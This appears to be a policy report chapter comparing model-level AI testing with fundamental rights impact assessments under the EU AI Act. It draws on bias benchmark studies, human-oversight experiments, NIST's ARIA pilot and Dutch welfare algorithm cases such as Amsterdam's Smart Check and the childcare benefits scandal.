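Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, counted how often anyone reports on the social effects of general-purpose models. They examined developers' release reports for 186 models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A vague statement such as "we check for bias" earned 1, a result without much explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to understand the test properly earned 3.

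| Subject | Developers' release reports that mention it (of 186) | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 15 | 0 |

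Outsiders' results are counted separately for each version of a model, so a single study of ten versions adds ten results. By this count, outsiders produced over eight times as many results on sensitive content as on privacy. Two thirds of developers' reports do not mention bias. The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that companies focus on toxic language because it can damage their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance are less of a reputational concern. Another said the company played down bias "given the current political climate".

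Outsiders' work scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. The comparison is skewed in the outsiders' favor because a developer that reported nothing on a subject received a zero, while an outsider who studied nothing does not appear in the data. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed outside studies, and they scored how fully a source described a test, not the quality of the test. A safer conclusion is that developers often publish nothing, and that outsiders who do publish usually explain their methods.

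Google had the highest overall average of any developer, at 1.30, with 2.0 for bias and 1.27 for privacy. OpenAI scored 1.47 for bias and 0.47 for privacy, and Anthropic scored 1.22 for bias and 0.11 for privacy. These averages cover models up to the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting by Google, Anthropic and Meta had become less detailed over time. Meta described its bias tests thoroughly for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the survey. Across all developers, the average for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 in the third, when the survey covered just 11 models.

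Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. A university with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but it cannot find out how many people labelled the training data, in which countries or for what pay, unless the developer discloses it. The outsiders' zero in the last row of the table is therefore unsurprising.

The survey leaves out effects such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power because they depend on how people use a model. A test can measure stereotypes in a model's output, but linking them to discrimination in society takes a different kind of study. Most of what belongs in a FRIA is among these omitted effects, so the benefits office would still have to do its assessment even if the developer's model scored perfectly on all seven subjects.

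### How the two kinds of check compare

The table compares the testing of an advanced general-purpose model under the Code of Practice with a FRIA under Article 27 of the AI Act.

| | Model-level testing under the Code | FRIA under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, in the versions that contribute to a risk | One organisation's use of one system |
| People considered | Users, malicious users and their possible victims, society at large | Groups whom this use is likely to affect |
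| Timing | During development, in full before release, then through monitoring | Before first use, then when the deployer considers that something has changed |
| Assessor | The developer, often with outside testers | The deployer |
| Evidence | Test scores, successful attacks, trials with experts | The office's procedures, the provider's information, sometimes interviews |
| Standard for passing | Criteria that the developer sets for itself | None in Article 27; the Charter's proportionality test applies separately |
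| Result | A report to the AI Office, with a published summary where necessary | A questionnaire sent to the national authority; public bodies also publish a summary for most uses |
| Consequence | The developer releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back | The deployer goes ahead, changes the use or drops it |

In both cases, the organisation that wants to go ahead also judges whether the result is good enough. The developer at least writes down its criteria before the decision. But a written threshold does not help an outsider much if nobody knows which score would cross it, as Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology threshold shows.

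The Code is much stricter than Article 27 about how assessors work. It requires evaluations that others can reproduce and teams with relevant expertise, and suggests a doctorate or three years' experience as an indication of that expertise. Article 27 requires neither, so a benefits office could give the FRIA to a trainee and still comply, as long as the trainee covered all six elements.

The evidence differs because of the format of each method, which has little to do with law. Reuel and colleagues liken an evaluation to a standardised test and an assessment to an essay exam. An evaluation's fixed questions make it possible to compare 186 models, while an assessment can reveal something that nobody thought to ask about. If a claimant mentions in an interview that her landlord charges a fee for every late payment, the office can add the fee to its FRIA the same day, but BBQ's fixed questions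 leave no way to record it.

Model testing is not completely separate from use, because under the Code developers should also consider the software that others may build around a model, and test the model with the tools it will probably have. This makes the tests more realistic about the software, including the screen a caseworker will see, but a developer cannot reproduce her workload, such as a backlog of forty files.

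### Do effects on rights arise only in use?

If a right can be affected only when somebody uses a system, testing a model for effects on rights rests on a misunderstanding of what a model is. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed came close to this view, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. The drafters' preference for leaving rights to the rules on systems suggests a similar view.

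The same errors by the fraud-ranking tool do far more harm in a city that stops payments than in one that sends letters, and testing the model will not reveal that difference.

Some data protection problems arise before anyone deploys a model, because language models can memorise parts of their training data. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a web page with a woman's name, address and medical history, and the model completes the rest when someone types the first line. The developer has already processed her personal data, and holds it in a form that others can extract, before any office has bought the model. CDT explains that the joint board of the EU's data protection authorities decided in 2024 that whether a model is anonymous must be assessed case by case. A tester can look for memorised data by typing the beginnings of known documents and checking what the model adds. A benefits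 office is very unlikely to identify the woman in its FRIA, since she may have no connection with the office.

Bias is a less clear case. A model's tendency to associate foreigners with fraud harms nobody until the model is used. But if testers find it in nearly every setting they try, an office would be foolish to wait for its own claimants' cases to confirm it. An assessor has to predict effects before they happen, and the tendency is a reason to expect interference with a right.

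### The case for testing upstream

CDT argues for including rights in the Code partly because developers are better placed to find and fix some faults than the organisations using their models. Suppose 2,000 benefits offices use the same language model to summarise claimants' files. The model leaves out the doctor's letter in 1% of files, but in 3% of files where the letter is a translation. If each office handles 100 translated letters a year, it can expect three omissions instead of one. The office would probably not notice, and if it did, it could not be sure of the cause, because a 1% rate would also produce three or more omissions in about 8% of years. The developer could run 10,000 files with translated letters and find about 300 omissions instead of 100, a difference too large to put down to chance. Across all the offices, the fault would cause about 4,000 extra omissions a year.

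The developer could also correct the fault for everyone. In a recent example from biological safety, the independent group SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model three weeks before its release in November 2026 (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of requests that it should have refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with all the usual safeguards had refused throughout, so the correction strengthened a second layer of protection. It took less than three weeks, and no customer had to do anything.

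Knowing what to test for is much harder when the concern is discrimination. SecureBio had a well-defined set of requests and a right answer to each. For bias, the number of groups multiplies quickly. Ten characteristics with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and the developer has to choose a few. It would probably test for gender and ethnicity bias before testing with translated medical letters. A caseworker in a city with many refugees might think of the letters at once.

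Developers may also have little reason to act on what they find. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if these support sales, affect business figures or are required by law. The fault in the summaries affects claimants, who are not the developer's customers, and the offices that are its customers have not noticed it. Upstream testing would help these claimants only if someone obliged the developer to look for such faults, as CDT wanted the Code to do.

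Correcting the model cannot prevent harm that comes from how an office works. If a caseworker has five minutes per file and accepts every summary, some claimants will lose their benefits even if the omission rate is only 1%, and the developer cannot give her more time. A good model at one company also does not protect claimants whose office uses a simple ranking tool from a small supplier, to which the Code does not apply.

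### What each can find

Of the three views, the evidence best supports the one that tests and rights assessments address different questions and that each is incomplete without the other. Testing finds faults that are too rare for one office to notice, personal data that a model has memorised, and weaknesses that will matter only when someone attacks the system. An assessment can establish that the office has no legal power to use the tool, that a less intrusive method would work, or that an appeal takes longer than a family can go without rent money.

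Model-level tests and rights assessments can also improve each other. A figure for omissions in translated letters would change what the office writes in its FRIA about risks and oversight. For example, the office might require caseworkers to open the original whenever a file contains a translation. A developer that heard from a few offices about translated letters would know to test for them. Both improvements depend on someone passing the information on.

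Sometimes one check is enough. An office with no legal basis for profiling claimants should stop, however well the model performs in tests. If a model can help a terrorist build a weapon, the developer should not wait for a benefits office to complete a FRIA. Using both checks matters most when a use is lawful in principle but its justification depends on how often the system fails and for whom. Most uses that an office would seriously consider are of this kind.

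The difference between the two assessments can also become an excuse. The developer can say that discrimination depends on how customers use its model, while the office can say that it bought a model that had passed its safety tests. Both statements may be true, but neither helps the claimant whose letter was left out of the summary. To prevent this, someone has to assign each fault to a specific party. The developer should be responsible for the missing letters, because it can measure and correct that fault, and the office should be responsible for the five minutes per file.

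Neither check covers the workers developers rely on to label training data and remove violent or sexual material from it. Reuel and colleagues describe this work as often badly paid and psychologically harmful. Testing the finished model will not reveal how its developer treated these workers, and Article 27 requires a deployer to consider only the people its own use will affect. The benefits office could describe every claimant's situation accurately and have no reason to mention the workers.

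## Do results from model tests predict what happens when people use the system?

A benefits office that reads a good bias score in a system card still has to guess how the model will handle the office's own files and what caseworkers will do with the output. Several research groups have tested such guesses in experiments and usually found that a score from one situation poorly predicted results in another. There are exceptions, and some of the experiments are smaller than their headline results suggest.

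### The same model with a longer task

Many bias benchmarks ask for a single word or a multiple-choice answer, while people mostly ask language models for longer texts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters, using gender stereotypes about jobs. Their benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). They ran it on 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. Then they asked the models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do each job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation and task, and counted how many were about men and how many about women.

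The results were scored in three ways. Below, m and f are the male and female shares for an occupation, s is the share that matches the occupation's usual gender, and a is the share that goes against it.

Neutrality = average of |m − f|

Skew = average of (m − f)

Stereotype = average of (s − a)

Suppose one model portrays 90% of nurses as women and 90% of engineers as men. It scores 0.8 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 0.8 for stereotype. A second model portrays 90% of both groups as women and scores 0.8 for neutrality, −0.8 for skew and 0 for stereotype. A buyer who looked only at neutrality would think the two models were equally biased, although only the first follows the stereotype.

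Lum and colleagues ranked seven models on the benchmark and on each realistic task, then measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

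The average is 0.12. Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on the benchmark, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, as many as would be expected from choosing a size at random.

The sample was very small, with only seven models from two families. The researchers also tested GPT-4 and Mixtral, but could not get the next-word probabilities that the benchmark needs. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the value of 0.57 could be chance or could reflect a real and fairly useful relationship. Lum and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using such benchmarks as stand-ins for real-world bias. They still expect the benchmarks to remain useful.

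Results on one realistic task barely predicted results on another, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. This should worry a benefits office more than their other result. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced English exercises, so making a test more realistic helps only if it resembles the office's intended use.

The experiment compared the text that models produced on different tasks, but didn't test the stories with children or have teachers decide whether to use the exercises. The researchers left out BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark in Anthropic's system cards, because its questions are harder to turn into longer tasks, so the result does not apply directly to BBQ scores. Developers have long since replaced all nine models.

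### The same task with more context

A model's behaviour can change even when the task stays the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants. They took 111 real IT résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over four wordings of this instruction.

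With these simple prompts, bias was close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model, and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an employer screened 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants with identical résumés, an 11-point gap would mean 110 more interviews for one group than for the other.

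Karvonen and Marks could not find a rule for when the bias appears. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted that language.

Every gap Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 paper on recruitment, cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan that found the opposite. In that audit, models that matched résumés to jobs favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1–2%. These studies used different models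 and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. But an employer who had read only one might check for discrimination against the wrong group, or not check at all.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. If a model favours white candidates by 20 points for one job and Black candidates by 20 points for another, the average gap is zero, even though applicants for both jobs have grounds to complain. Wilson and Caliskan averaged their results by model or occupation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses their data, partly to describe how severe the consequences are.

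A human reviewer would have had trouble noticing the bias that Karvonen and Marks found. In the 63 résumés they examined where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent the bias, because models also favoured otherwise anonymous candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college.

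One method developed in a simple setting did work in a realistic one. Using short artificial texts, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity for Black and white people, and for men and women. While the model screened real résumés, they shifted its internal activity to the midpoint of that difference, so that it could no longer easily distinguish the groups. In the realistic prompts, this usually cut the gap between groups to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an office that rents a commercial model would have to ask the developer to apply it.

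The experiment shows how context affects a model's recommendations, but no employer acted on them. Most prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the researchers compared only two racial groups and two genders, using models from 2025 and earlier. A newer model may well show no gap when given Meta's careers page, but that would not establish how it behaves when given a benefits office's guidance on fraud.

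### The person who acts on the output

Offices usually rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes, and a FRIA has to describe that oversight. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. The AI Act's article on human oversight covers this bias explicitly and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets reviewers stay aware of it.

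Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far people follow biased advice. The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. They had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships suggested their race. The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to construction manager.

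The researchers made up the AI advice so they could control its bias. Each participant worked through four scenarios, one each with no advice, balanced advice, moderately biased advice and severely biased advice. The moderately biased advice copied the preferences of real models, favoring white over Black candidates for well-paid jobs about 84% of the time. The severely biased advice recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for badly paid ones. For some participants, the researchers reversed both biases.

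HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured the same group it did, and when it was severely biased, they chose that group about 90% of the time. They followed the advice whether it favoured white or non-white candidates, so it was not simply confirming what they already believed.

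A model test that measured the bias of the advice in this same task would have predicted the participants' choices rather well, because the human reviewers passed most of the bias on. Their review therefore gave little protection against it.

An official may behave differently from the participants. The researchers had matched the résumés for quality, so a participant who followed the advice never had to reject a clearly better candidate. A caseworker reviewing a fraud flag sometimes has a payslip in the file that shows the flag is wrong. She also has training, a manager and the prospect of an appeal. But she may have forty more files to read that day, and she could get into trouble for overruling a flag that turns out to be right. We can't tell from the experiment which of these pressures would have more influence. Its results will date more slowly than the others', because they depend on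 how people respond to advice and not on any particular model.

Previous experience of hiring or of AI may not help much. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that it made no difference to how people responded. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could accept its inconsistent recommendations. In Wilson's experiment, people's opinion of the advice affected how they responded, although some who thought it poor or unimportant still followed it under certain conditions.

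An implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people link race with status, had a modest effect. Participants who took one first were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in their training. Participants took the test and chose candidates in the same session, so an office cannot assume that the effect would last for months after training.

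Wilson and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a machine's bias, and one that found people over-relied on the machine less when the task was easy. Human decisions can be biased too. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which the gap between men's and women's interview rates was almost two thirds smaller when a simple language model screened résumés than when human recruiters did. Adding a human check at that company could have made the result less fair.

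People can also trust an AI system too little. In a study of chest X-rays, radiologists with AI help did no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Doctors diagnosing written cases with a language model did only slightly better than those without one, and again the model alone did best.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers behind the hiring experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The evidence supports this for rules that only require a human to be present, but it does not show that oversight always fails. Reviewers sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice, so an office has to measure what its own reviewers do.

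### The person who asks the questions

Caseworkers receive a fraud flag whether or not they ask for it, but chatbot users decide whether to ask and what to tell the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

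The researchers then randomly divided 1,298 adults in the UK into four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the fourth used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the models were given the full scenario without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47% of the comparison group did.

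| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions in the participant's answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None assigned | n/a | n/a | 0.55–0.67 |

The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Chance may explain some of these changes in rank, but a hospital that chose the model that scored highest when tested alone would have had little reason to expect the best results for patients.

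People often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. When the model did name the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

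Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones. This matters to developers who use simulated conversations to test a model's safety.

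The participants weren't ill themselves but read about somebody else's symptoms, so they could leave out a detail because they hadn't noticed it on the page. A person with a terrible headache knows she has it, though she may also be frightened and type less. The three models are now old, and a model that asked better follow-up questions could prevent many of these omissions.

*MentalHospital* (July 2026) tested that skill more recently, comparing 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The experts scored higher than the best models on professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), which includes gathering information efficiently. The best models scored higher on expressed empathy and diagnostic rigour. Gathering information was therefore still a relative weakness for the models. But the patients were simulated, and Bean's results are a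 reason not to rely on the exact size of the gap.

A benefits chatbot has the same two weak points. A claimant may not mention that her partner has moved out because she doesn't know it affects her payment. If the chatbot then gives her three possible rules, she may choose the wrong one. Testing the chatbot on complete, well-written questions would miss both problems.

### The setting

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of a model's capabilities can show whether its output is accurate or toxic, but reveal little about the human and social factors that matter in schools, hospitals or workplaces. To find out how people use a system in practice, researchers run field tests, in which people use it for their own purposes in realistic conditions.

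The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine the approaches. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested the applications in three ways. The model tests used a short, fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. In the field tests, people pursued a general goal in their own words until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

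Specialists annotated 508 of the resulting conversations, and NIST converted their judgements and the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. The pilot report, by NIST (2025), gives three examples:

| Application | Model test | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

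NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task. Within each row, however, the scores differ considerably between tests. The model test gave the lowest risk for trips and television but by far the highest for meals, perhaps because its eight prompts combined a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for food that was "the more raw, the better". Few people planning their own dinner would ask for all of that. Each application got its highest score from a different kind of test, so no single kind would have found the worst result for all three.

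Users of the meal planner did not always notice what specialists noticed. In the field tests, the score based on users' answers was 2.03, and the score based on specialists' judgements was 3.56. A user who does not know that soy sauce usually contains wheat may be happy with a recipe that will make her guest ill. An office that asks claimants only whether they are satisfied with its chatbot could miss mistakes in the same way.

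These are example scores from a pilot of a handful of applications, so they don't show how often model tests and field tests give different results. NIST also used stand-in tasks, with television plots representing private or dangerous information and meal planning representing risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. An application that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a medical record, and the testers had much less at stake than a claimant does. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme does not certify anything.

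NIST has since moved towards tests that organisations design for their own uses. It asked for comments on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon in August 2026 (NIST, 2026), and in September it published a manual for planning evaluations like those in the pilot.

A benefits office could run a field test in stages. It might first run the fraud-ranking tool on current cases without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with what caseworkers found by their usual methods. This puts no claimant at risk from a wrong flag, although the tool still processes claimants' data. It doesn't show how caseworkers respond to the tool. To learn that, the office could give caseworkers closed cases with known outcomes, show the flags to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers, and compare the two groups' decisions. A live pilot, such as the one Amsterdam ran with a model for checking welfare applications,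 comes closest to real use, but it exposes people to the tool's mistakes, so the office should keep paying them while it investigates.

### What a deployer may infer from a good score

A good test score is evidence about the output an office will get if the test used the same version of the model, similar files and the instructions that the office will use. The more the test differed from those conditions, the weaker the evidence. A good score on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes justifies little more than putting a model on a shortlist.

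A bad score is easier to interpret because it proves that the failure can happen. It is a reason to investigate the product, but not always to reject it. The meal planner's score of 6.30 might matter much more for a hospital kitchen than for a barbecue recipe website.

An office can cheaply do some of the missing testing itself. Suppose it wants a language model to recommend which claims need a closer look. It runs 500 old files through the model twice, once with a local name and once with a foreign-sounding name. The recommendation changes in 20 files, and in 15 of those the foreign-sounding name gets the closer look. If the name made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the office should look into it. Even if no recommendation had changed, the true rate of changed recommendations could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 people in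 an office with 10,000 claimants.

Even a well-matched score covers only part of what happens to a claimant. For a model that summarises files, the share of files with a harmful mistake is roughly:

Uncaught omissions = omission rate × share of omissions that caseworkers miss

Suppose one office uses a model whose summaries leave out an important document in 1% of files, and its hurried caseworkers miss 90% of these omissions. Another office uses a worse model, which leaves one out in 3% of files, but its caseworkers open the originals and miss only 20% of the omissions. The first office has uncaught omissions in 0.9% of files and the second in 0.6%, so the office with the better model does more harm. Within a single office, the better model should still lead to fewer uncaught omissions, unless caseworkers stop opening the originals because the summaries are nearly always right.

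The developer can measure only the first number in that formula. The office can estimate the second by removing documents from a few hundred test summaries and counting how many omissions its caseworkers catch in a normal working day. Without this test, the office has no basis for claiming in its FRIA that human oversight will correct the model's mistakes.

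## What have deployed systems shown about each kind of check?

Governments have used software to score claimants and match faces for years. A few of these systems have unusually full records of what officials checked, what they missed and who was harmed as a result. Among the best documented are three Dutch systems for finding fraud and errors in benefits and two British facial recognition systems.

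### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam started to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were selecting them by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late in the meantime. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

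Smart Check scored applications on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men.

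The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model, based on results that the city calculated for the journalists:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
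| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure because flags on them were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups.

The model could not have equalised every measure of error if the groups really differed in how often they made serious errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another have made such errors. In both groups, a model catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications. In the first group, it makes 50 right flags and 90 wrong ones, so 64% of its flags are wrong. In the second, it makes 100 right flags and 80 wrong ones, so 44% are wrong. A city has to choose which inequality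 it can defend, and it cannot make that choice from the data alone.

To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors counted for less, and similar cases with a Western applicant counted for more. On past applications, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly vanished. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not looked at parenthood.

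Officials also asked for outside opinions. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its members first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and their comments led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

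The city went ahead, and in 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The city had wanted to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

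The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two. The published percentages also do not show how much of the reversal was due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

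The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. That might well have helped reduce the excess of investigations, which Lighthouse Reports suspects came from setting the cut-off score too low. But tuning could not answer the Participation Council's objection that the city should not score every applicant to find a few fraudsters. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that officials could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens would do. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

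Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of how the national tax authority had handled childcare benefits. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

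The Pulitzer Center reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The model influenced whom officials checked, but what happened next depended on the law and how officials applied it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back from anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share. A mother who had received €10,000 and lacked receipts for €300 could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused an ordinary repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

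Some families came under suspicion without any score. In one case, investigators suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven, and the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 of the agency's clients before establishing what each of them had done.

Even if the tax authority had removed nationality from the model and equalised its error rates, the repayment rule would still have ruined families, though their nationalities would have been more evenly mixed. A milder rule might have let a parent with €300 of missing receipts repay only €300, but the model would still have discriminated. Testing error rates by nationality, or just reading the list of indicators, would have exposed the discrimination. Finding the problem with the repayment rule required asking what happened to parents after officials selected their files.

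An assessor who asked that in 2015 would have found the courts upholding the practice. She could still have reported that the policy was disastrous for families, even if it was lawful as far as anyone knew, but the report would have made a difference only if her employer was willing to listen. In March 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised that it had treated the parents in the Eindhoven case wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not act on the advice. The affair became public through the parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, a few members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. The state later offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

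### SyRI

A court stopped another Dutch government system for detecting fraud, SyRI (System Risk Indication), without identifying anyone the system had wrongly flagged. SyRI combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. A risk model gave people points for each suspicious sign and marked anyone whose total was above a cut-off as a possible case. After a review, the authorities could keep a risk report on that person for up to two years without telling them.

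Civil society groups sued the state over SyRI, and a trade union joined them. Secrecy was central to their case. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might then adapt their behaviour. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) states that the court could not check the state's description.

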